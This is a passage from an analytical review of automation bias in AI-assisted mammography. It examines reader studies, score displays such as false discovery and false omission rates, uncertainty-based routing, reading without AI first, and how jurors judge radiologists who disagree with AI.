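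With AI, the readers' specificity nearly doubled from 21 per cent. Dismissing every false mark can't explain that increase, because the readers would then have cleared only as many healthy women as before. Something must have made them less suspicious of these women than they had been without AI.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three regions, two with scores of 35 per cent and one with 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did so with AI. The scores are one possible explanation. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the AI can mark a region and still give it a score that most readers would find reassuring, so a reader who was already worried about that region might relax. The AI's marks may also have been in different places from the readers' own. In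 that case, readers may have dropped a suspicion because the AI had not marked that spot. The same habit would make them dismiss a real cancer that the AI had missed.

The order of the rounds could also explain some of the change. In the first round, without AI, readers recalled 71 per cent of the women whose cancers the AI missed and 79 per cent of the healthy women it flagged. In the second round, with AI, they recalled 39 and 61 per cent. Recalls fell in both groups, as they would if readers had become more cautious about recalling anyone. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found a similar shift with the same company's software, also in a second session on a set where cancer was common. A control group that read twice without AI would show how much of the fall came from the second reading. General caution is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because recalls fell by 32 percentage points where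 the AI had missed a cancer and by 18 where it had flagged a healthy woman. However, each group had only 14 examinations, so some of that difference could be due to the particular images.

The changes in gaze were small. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without, or about 11 instead of 12 over a 25-second reading. On false alarms, fixations shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the false alarms. Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the "visual search itself contracted" and that this explains the loss of sensitivity. One fewer fixation seems too small a change to explain why readers missed four or five more cancers in 14, unless that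 fixation would have landed on the cancer.

The Dutch results suggest another explanation, since most of the misses involved cancers that the radiologist had looked at for more than a second. A British reader may have seen the patch, noticed that the AI had not marked it and decided it was harmless. That would be a failure of judgement rather than search, and telling readers to keep looking would not correct it. The researchers report that gaze changed only on examinations where the AI was wrong, which counts against familiarity as the cause, since familiarity should have affected the other examinations too.

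Negative AI results were also unusually unreliable in this set, where 14 of the 20 were wrong. In a clinic where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, an AI that detects 90 per cent of cancers and clears 90 per cent of healthy women would be wrong in only about 1 in 1,500 of its negative results. A reader who spent less time on examinations the AI had cleared would usually lose nothing and could spend the time on harder ones. The drop from 71 to 39 per cent therefore describes what happens to a cancer once the AI has missed it, but does not measure how often the AI misses one.

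Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to minimise missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms, but not to increase the number of marks. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. For any one algorithm, the two aims conflict because lowering the threshold to catch more cancers also adds marks. The added marks would have the lowest scores, and readers may find them easiest to ignore.

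### Wrong categories and the proposed safeguard

An earlier experiment showed how far a wrong classification can mislead radiologists. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes the 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results by radiologists' experience.

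| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. These falls of 37 to 60 points combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, because the radiologists did not read the mammograms unaided. The task also required the exact category, so a radiologist who chose 1 instead of 2 would count as wrong, although both lead to routine screening.

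Dratsch suggested several safeguards, including showing the probability of each output so that users could see how confident the system was. This makes sense if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Radiologists would then have more reason to scrutinise a suggestion of "BI-RADS 2, 55 per cent" than one of "BI-RADS 2, 98 per cent".

Later evidence gives this idea little support. The 220 physicians who read chest X-rays often followed wrong advice even though it came with a percentage, but that percentage was random. Seeing probabilities made the students who answered logic questions more sceptical of right answers as well as wrong ones. The Milan heatmaps look like a more promising way to catch wrong categories.

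The experiments by Taib and Gommers, which used real scores from commercial products, show that when an AI misses a cancer, it has given that cancer a low malignancy score. Displaying the score would therefore further reassure the radiologist. Calibration would not solve this, because 1 in 100 women with a calibrated score of 1 per cent has cancer, and her score is the same as the others'. A separate measure of the AI's uncertainty might help if it were higher for missed cancers than for healthy women. Nobody seems to have repeated Dratsch's experiment with such a measure and errors the AI actually made, so his proposal remains largely untested.

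### How residents explain their changes of mind

A wrong score can also make radiologists more confident in a category they leave unchanged. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten Romanian residents assessed 223 breasts, then reassessed them four weeks later with AI and with their earlier answers in view. The software marked suspicious regions and labeled the level of suspicion as none, low, medium or high, without a number. Whenever residents changed a BI-RADS category or their confidence in it, they had to choose one of three reasons.

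| Stated reason | Category changed (216 readings) | Only confidence changed (325 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| AI highlighted an overlooked finding | 36.6% | 5.5% |
| Trust in AI over own initial judgement | 32.4% | 83.4% |
| Other or unclear | 31.0% | 11.1% |

Residents who changed a category often said that the AI had shown them something new. Those who changed only their confidence rarely said this, and mostly cited trust in the AI. They seem to have been reassured without looking at the image again, but the available answers exaggerate this pattern. A resident who became more confident because the AI agreed with them had no suitable answer. The nearest was "Trust in AI over initial judgement", although the two did not conflict.

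Residents changed their categories largely in line with the AI's level of suspicion. They lowered 67 categories and raised 12 when the AI reported no findings, and raised 63 and lowered 3 when it reported high suspicion. Of the 216 changes, 131 brought the residents closer to a panel of two experts and 80 took them further away. Residents changed the category in 27.0 per cent of readings where they had rated their confidence at 2 out of 5, but in only 3.6 per cent where they had rated it at 5. Deferring to the AI when unsure is sensible if the AI does better on those cases, but harmful if both misread the same images, as they did in Gommers's experiment.

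### From a percentage to a biopsy

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, studied the last step, from the category to the decision about treatment or follow-up. They gave 20 radiology residents in Turkey 15 invented cases, written by ChatGPT-4 Turbo and checked by two breast radiologists. Each case described a patient and her imaging findings in words. The residents had no image to search, so the AI's estimate could affect their decisions only through their judgement.

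Every case included the line "AI estimated malignancy risk", followed by a percentage and a sentence interpreting it. The researchers randomly assigned each resident one version of each case, with either a suitable estimate or a deliberately wrong one, so nobody read the same case twice. The two estimates differed by 33 to 80 percentage points. Residents chose a BI-RADS category and, separately, a recommendation such as biopsy or routine screening.

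| Correct answers | Right estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents, category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage residents, management | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents, category | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced residents, management | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The wrong estimates misled early-stage residents badly and had almost no effect on advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Experience protected the advanced residents more than it protected the radiologists in Dratsch's study, perhaps because the errors were easier to recognise: the written findings were clear, and the estimates were far from what they indicated. Advanced residents rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at a median of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for early-stage residents.

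The study claims that the estimates affected residents' choice of management more than their choice of category. Residents categorised 93 cases correctly despite a wrong estimate, but in 18 of these (19.4 per cent) they still chose the management that fitted the estimate. The researchers describe this as surrendering the decision while keeping an independent view of the findings. They report the opposite mismatch, a wrong category with the right management, in only 4.3 per cent of evaluations.

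The second figure is inconsistent with the study's totals. Residents gave 150 answers after seeing a wrong estimate, of which 93 had the right category and 101 had the right management. If 18 of the 93 had the wrong management, at most 75 answers had both right. At least 26 answers (17 per cent of the 150) must then have had the right management but the wrong category, so this mismatch was more common than the reverse. The residents also never recorded a plan before seeing the estimate, so some of the 18 answers might have had the wrong management even without it.

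Overall, accuracy still fell more for management (16.7 points) than for the category (10.7 points), as the researchers suggest. But the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 6.9 to 26.5 for management and from −0.2 to 21.6 for the category, so the two effects could easily be the same size. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the percentage from that of the sentence that interpreted it.

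There are good reasons to think that a percentage could affect the decision to biopsy more than the choice of category. The category summarises features that the radiologist can point to, such as a smooth or irregular margin, and a percentage does not change those features. The decision to biopsy depends on risk, which the percentage appears to measure. A resident who considers a lump "probably benign" might keep it in category 3 and still order a biopsy after reading "60 per cent", because an unnecessary biopsy seems a smaller mistake than a missed cancer.

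Fear of blame could have the same effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine readers to examine brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Two said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Their concern may be realistic. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. But the AI changed the readers' judgement as well as their actions. When it marked a false aneurysm, the three least experienced readers recommended a further MRI for 21 of 30 findings, compared with 9 without AI, and rated only 7 as certainly not an aneurysm, compared with 19.

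Fear of blame also cannot explain the largest effect among the Turkish residents. When the AI gave a malignant case a falsely low risk, the proportion of correct management decisions by early-stage residents fell from 92 to 48 per cent. A resident worried about a lawsuit would have ordered the biopsy anyway. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that inexperienced residents used the estimate for reassurance, and a low number can be reassuring even when the written findings describe a cancer.

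## Displays proposed in place of a bare score

A radiologist can't tell from a score alone how often such scores are right. Some researchers propose adding that information to the display, or replacing the number with advice on when to rely on the AI. Others propose using the score to decide who reads the examination, or hiding it until the radiologist has recorded an opinion. Few of these proposals have been properly tested with radiologists.

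### Six limitations of a score

In *Is a score enough?*, Bernstein and colleagues list six reasons why a score is hard to use. Two, discussed earlier, are that products have different scales and that an update can change a single product's scale. The third is that radiologists may draw different conclusions from the same score, so that one orders a biopsy at 2 and another waits for a 3. The fourth is that a radiologist's own interpretation may change with experience. Fifth, radiologists don't know how the scores are distributed, so they can't tell whether a 3 is common or rare among their patients. Sixth, many displays use red and green for severity, although about 8 per cent of men of European descent are red-green colour-blind, the colours don't mean the same thing in every culture, and monitors' colours change with age.

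The list comes mostly from general psychology, not from watching radiologists use scores. If radiologists interpreted scores very differently from one another, AI might be expected to make them disagree more. In Singapore, Goh and colleagues found that readers agreed with one another slightly more when they used AI. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the figure rose from 0.54 to 0.60 among junior residents and from 0.66 to 0.71 among consultants, though neither change was statistically significant. Radiologists may still interpret scores differently, since other parts of the AI's output could have increased agreement even if the score reduced it.

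### Error rates for each score

Bernstein and colleagues propose showing two error rates beside each score, calculated as if that score were the threshold for a positive result. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of examinations with that score or higher that are free of cancer. The false omission rate (FOR) is the share of examinations with lower scores that have cancer. Each hospital would calculate both rates from its own past examinations, so they would reflect local prevalence without the correction formula described earlier.

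Suppose 10,000 women attend screening, 60 of them have cancer, and the AI has 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity at the displayed score.

| AI score | Cancer | No cancer | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the displayed score | 54 | 994 | 1,048 | FDR = 994/1,048 = 94.8% |
| Below it | 6 | 8,946 | 8,952 | FOR = 6/8,952 = 0.07% |

Of the women at or above the score, 5.2 per cent have cancer, more than eight times the share among all the women screened. A radiologist shown the FDR might still conclude that the AI is nearly always wrong, and ignore it. The AI has also missed one cancer in ten, but a radiologist might take an FOR of 0.07 per cent as a reason to stop searching.

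Both rates look extreme mainly because cancer is rare. An AI that flagged women at random would have an FDR of 99.4 per cent and a FOR of 0.6 per cent, so a radiologist should compare the displayed rates with those figures, not with 0 or 100. The rates are also easy to confuse with the false positive and false negative rates, which are both 10 per cent in this example. Bernstein and colleagues describe the FOR as the rate at which an examination with disease gets a lower score, which sounds more like the false negative rate.

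Chung, Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *A universal translator for AI scores*, estimated the false discovery rate (FDR) and false omission rate (FOR) for an open-source program using 130,712 mammograms, 907 of them with cancer. At the low end of the scale, the FDR was 99.27 per cent and the FOR 0.03 per cent. At the high end, they were 60.98 and 0.65 per cent. A radiologist learns almost nothing from the FDR at the low end or the FOR at the high end. Nearly every woman scores above the lowest thresholds, so the FDR there is close to the share of all the women who had no cancer (99.31 per cent), and nearly every woman scores below the highest thresholds, so the FOR there is close to the prevalence (0.69 per cent).

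### Why the rates do not apply to one woman

Both rates pool everyone on one side of a threshold, so neither gives the chance of cancer at one particular score. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) contains data, published for another purpose, that show the size of the resulting error. The team ran the open-source model Mirai on 114,229 mammograms from one centre in San Francisco, 864 of which preceded a cancer diagnosis within a year. The paper lists the cancers above and below each threshold, so subtracting one row from another gives the share of cancers in a narrow band of scores.

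| Displayed score | Cancer among all higher scores (1 − FDR) | Cancer among scores up to 0.05 higher | Cancer among all other scores (FOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.12% |
| 0.20 | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.26% |
| 0.50 | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.44% |
| 0.80 | 30% | 20% | 0.67% |

Of the 6,099 women who scored between 0.20 and 0.25, only 54 (0.9 per cent) had cancer. But a radiologist who sees a score just above 0.20 with an FDR of 97.8 per cent could reasonably conclude that the woman has a 2.2 per cent chance of cancer, just over the BI-RADS threshold for biopsy. As long as cancer becomes more common as scores rise, the FDR will overstate the risk for a woman at the score threshold and the FOR will understate it.

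A hospital could instead show how often women with nearly the same score had cancer, which is in effect a calibrated probability. These rates are imprecise because narrow score bands contain few cases. Of the 183 women who scored between 0.80 and 0.85, 37 had cancer, giving a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 14 to 26 per cent. The pooled rates are steadier, but they suit the different decision of where a clinic should set its threshold.

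No published experiment seems to have tested FDR and FOR displays on readers. Bernstein and colleagues propose having radiologists read the same images twice, about 30 days apart, once with the score alone and once with the two rates added, in a balanced order. They expect radiologists to agree more often and raise fewer false alarms when they see the rates. A third condition with a calibrated probability would test whether pooled rates are the right thing to add. The closest existing evidence is discouraging, since the Dutch radiologists who saw predictive values beside lung nodules found them hard to interpret.

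### A zone for unreliable results

At the RSNA conference that ended in December 2026, Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do presented a display that sorts mammograms into three zones. The AI's positive results are reliable in the rule-in zone and its negative results in the rule-out zone. In the uncertain zone, radiologists should rely on their own assessment. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports large gains.

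| Reading | Sensitivity | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

Specificity, PPV and AUC did not differ significantly between unaided reading and reading with AI. Hall's summary line gives the sensitivity with three zones as 93 per cent, but the other figures fit 95 better. Assuming all three conditions used the same cases, the sensitivities and NPVs imply that specificity with three zones was about 1.2 times the unaided figure if sensitivity was 95 per cent, and about 1.6 times if it was 93. A 60 per cent rise in specificity would be hard to reconcile with the finding that it did not differ significantly.

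An NPV of 66 per cent means that a third of the women whom unaided readers cleared had cancer. Cancers must therefore have made up roughly half of the set, so the NPVs can't be applied to screening. A 33-point rise in sensitivity with no detectable change in AUC is also strange, unless there were few readers or cases. Bahl called for larger reader studies.

It is unclear how the zones produced so large a gain. Readers get no help from the AI in the uncertain zone, so they would probably find about as many cancers there as they did unaided. If they found 61.7 per cent of the cancers in that zone and every cancer outside it, an overall sensitivity of 95 per cent would mean that at most 13 per cent of the cancers were in the uncertain zone. The AI would have had to be confident, and nearly always right, about the other cancers, which made up at least 87 per cent of the total. Alternatively,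 readers may have taken "uncertain" as a warning and recalled women they would otherwise have cleared.

The display comes close to providing the separate measure of uncertainty that Dratsch's safeguard seemed to need. But if the cancers the AI misses fall in the rule-out zone, the display falsely reassures radiologists more than a bare score would.

### Letting the AI's certainty decide who reads

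If radiologists combine the AI's number badly with their own judgement, one answer is to stop asking them to do so. Agarwal and colleagues reached that conclusion for most chest X-rays. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how Sarah Verboom, a doctoral candidate at Radboud University Medical Center, and her colleagues simulated a similar arrangement for Dutch breast screening.

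They used 41,469 past examinations, half to choose the thresholds and half to test the strategy. For each examination, the AI computed a probability of malignancy and an estimate of its own uncertainty. When it was certain, it cleared or recalled the woman alone. Otherwise, two radiologists read the examination as usual. The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the mean probability for the most suspicious region. For a probability p, entropy is

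H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is one half.

The AI alone would have read 38 per cent of the examinations. The recall rate would have been 23.6 per 1,000 instead of 23.9, and the cancer detection rate 6.6 per 1,000 instead of 6.7. The AI's AUC was 0.96 for readings classed as certain and 0.87 for those classed as uncertain, so the certainty measure separated its more accurate readings from its less accurate ones.

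But entropy measures only how far a probability is from one half, so a network that is confidently wrong will have low entropy. The strategy would have missed ductal carcinoma in situ in a 52-year-old woman whose examination had a score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, which was low enough to count as certain. One of the two original radiologists had also missed the cancer, rating the breast negative.

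Routing would also leave radiologists with many of the examinations they find hardest. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations where the AI was uncertain. Misses also overlapped in the San Francisco data, where radiologists had failed to recall 37 per cent of the women whose cancers Mirai scored at 0.20 or lower, compared with 10 per cent of those whose cancers scored higher. A radiologist would therefore also have missed some of the cancers that an AI wrongly clears, so routing adds fewer missed cancers than the AI's misses alone suggest.

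It isn't clear that routing needs a separate measure of uncertainty. In *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022) used 122,969 Norwegian examinations to simulate a rule based only on a score from 1 to 10. Clearing everyone who scored 5 or less would have halved the reading and lowered the share of women with a screen-detected cancer from 0.61 to 0.60 per cent; clearing everyone who scored 9 or less would have lowered it to 0.53 per cent. Under the Norwegian rule a radiologist took part in every recall decision, whereas in the Dutch simulation the AI alone would have made 19 per cent of them. Verboom's team suggests a variant closer to the Norwegian rule, quoted in AJMC's *AI-assisted mammography practical applications*, in which the AI would read alone only when the score is low and its certainty high.

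*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models the combined accuracy of the radiologist and the AI from the accuracy of each and the correlation between their scores. In this model, such a scheme can improve accuracy even when the AI does not outperform the radiologist. When the AI is much better, though, adding the radiologist may not improve on the AI alone.

All these simulations rely on decisions that radiologists made under the old system, and routing could change how they read. With a threshold of 0.05, Mirai would have cleared 36 per cent of the San Francisco examinations, including 30 whose cancers radiologists had caught. Bernstein and colleagues calculate that the strategy would lose no cancers overall if radiologists found 30 per cent of the 129 cancers they had originally missed among the remaining examinations, a figure chosen only as an illustration.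 Radiologists might read a smaller, more suspicious caseload better, but they might also recall more healthy women because they would know that the AI had not cleared these women.

### Reading first without AI

A more modest change keeps the score but delays it until the radiologist has recorded an opinion, as in a sequential reader study. The radiologist can then finish searching the image before any mark narrows the search. Recording the opinion first also gives the software the information it would need to adjust its score for overlap, and shows where the radiologist and the software disagree.

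How a radiologist should respond to a disagreement with the AI is less obvious. Goh and colleagues' figures imply that the AI was right in 55 per cent of its disagreements with consultants, 63 per cent of those with senior residents and 67 per cent of those with junior residents. In 157 of the 174 readings where the AI was right and a consultant was wrong, the consultant had missed a cancer. Consultants would still have missed those cancers if they had always kept their first opinion, but always switching to the AI's answer would have made them wrong in almost half of the disagreements.

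In an interview for AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein said that having radiologists first read a case without AI is one possible safeguard against automation bias, though it would lengthen reading times. He also said that wrong AI output can lead radiologists to misread cases they had read correctly without it. The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023) describes an experiment by his group in which wrong output increased both false alarms and missed cancers.

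Recording an opinion first did not prevent this among the dermatology readers who saw false probabilities or the Milan radiologists who saw altered categories. It may make a change of mind easier to notice, but it gives the radiologist no new evidence about whether the AI is right. The strongest argument for reading first may be that it preserves a thorough search. The Milan results provide little evidence about that because they concern the choice of a category.

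### What jurors think of an ignored result

Radiologists may also follow the AI because they fear having to defend a disagreement in court. Grayson Baird, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether showing jurors error rates would change that risk. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed, and 682 about one sued for missing a lung cancer. Each person saw one of five versions of the case and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

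| Version | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, FOR of 1% disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, FDR of 50% disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, jurors were significantly harsher when the AI result was correct than when there was no AI, and disclosing the FDR removed that difference. In the cancer case, disclosure lowered the share siding with the patient by only 5.6 points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people in each group.

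In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein explains that people think of AI as "magic" until they learn that it makes mistakes. This fits an FDR of 50 per cent better than an FOR of 1 per cent, which makes the AI look very reliable but also helped the radiologist. Perhaps each rate gave jurors a reason for what the radiologist had done. Overruling a flag seems sensible if half of all flags are false, and so does accepting a negative result if 99 in 100 are correct.

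There is some evidence that such worries affect how radiologists read images. In the experiment The Brown Daily Herald describes, radiologists were more likely to agree with the AI, and made more errors, when they believed its result would stay in the patient's file. Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then suffer anxiety and undergo further tests.

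Disclosing error rates might ease this pressure, but the jurors' answers suggest it would do so unevenly. When the radiologist missed a brain bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient was 23 points higher if the AI had found the bleed than if it had also missed it. The gap was 15 points when the error rates were disclosed. For the cancer, the gap was 15 points without disclosure and 17 with it, so a radiologist would have had just as much reason to defer to the AI. A low FOR also gives the most protection to a radiologist who accepts a negative result, which was the situation in which the British readers missed so many cancers. If radiologists came to count on that protection, disclosure could increase the more dangerous kind of overreliance. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the jurors never considered a radiologist who ordered a needless biopsy.

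Reading a scan first without AI may offer radiologists legal protection even if it does little to prevent errors. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, 74.7 per cent sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it without AI and then again with it, 52.9 per cent did (p = 0.0002). In the second case the radiologist had formed an independent opinion and also looked twice, and the experiment can't show which of these influenced the jurors. A version in which the radiologist looked twice after seeing the flag would separate the two. AJMC (2026) points out that it is also unknown whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI had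 missed the bleed as well.
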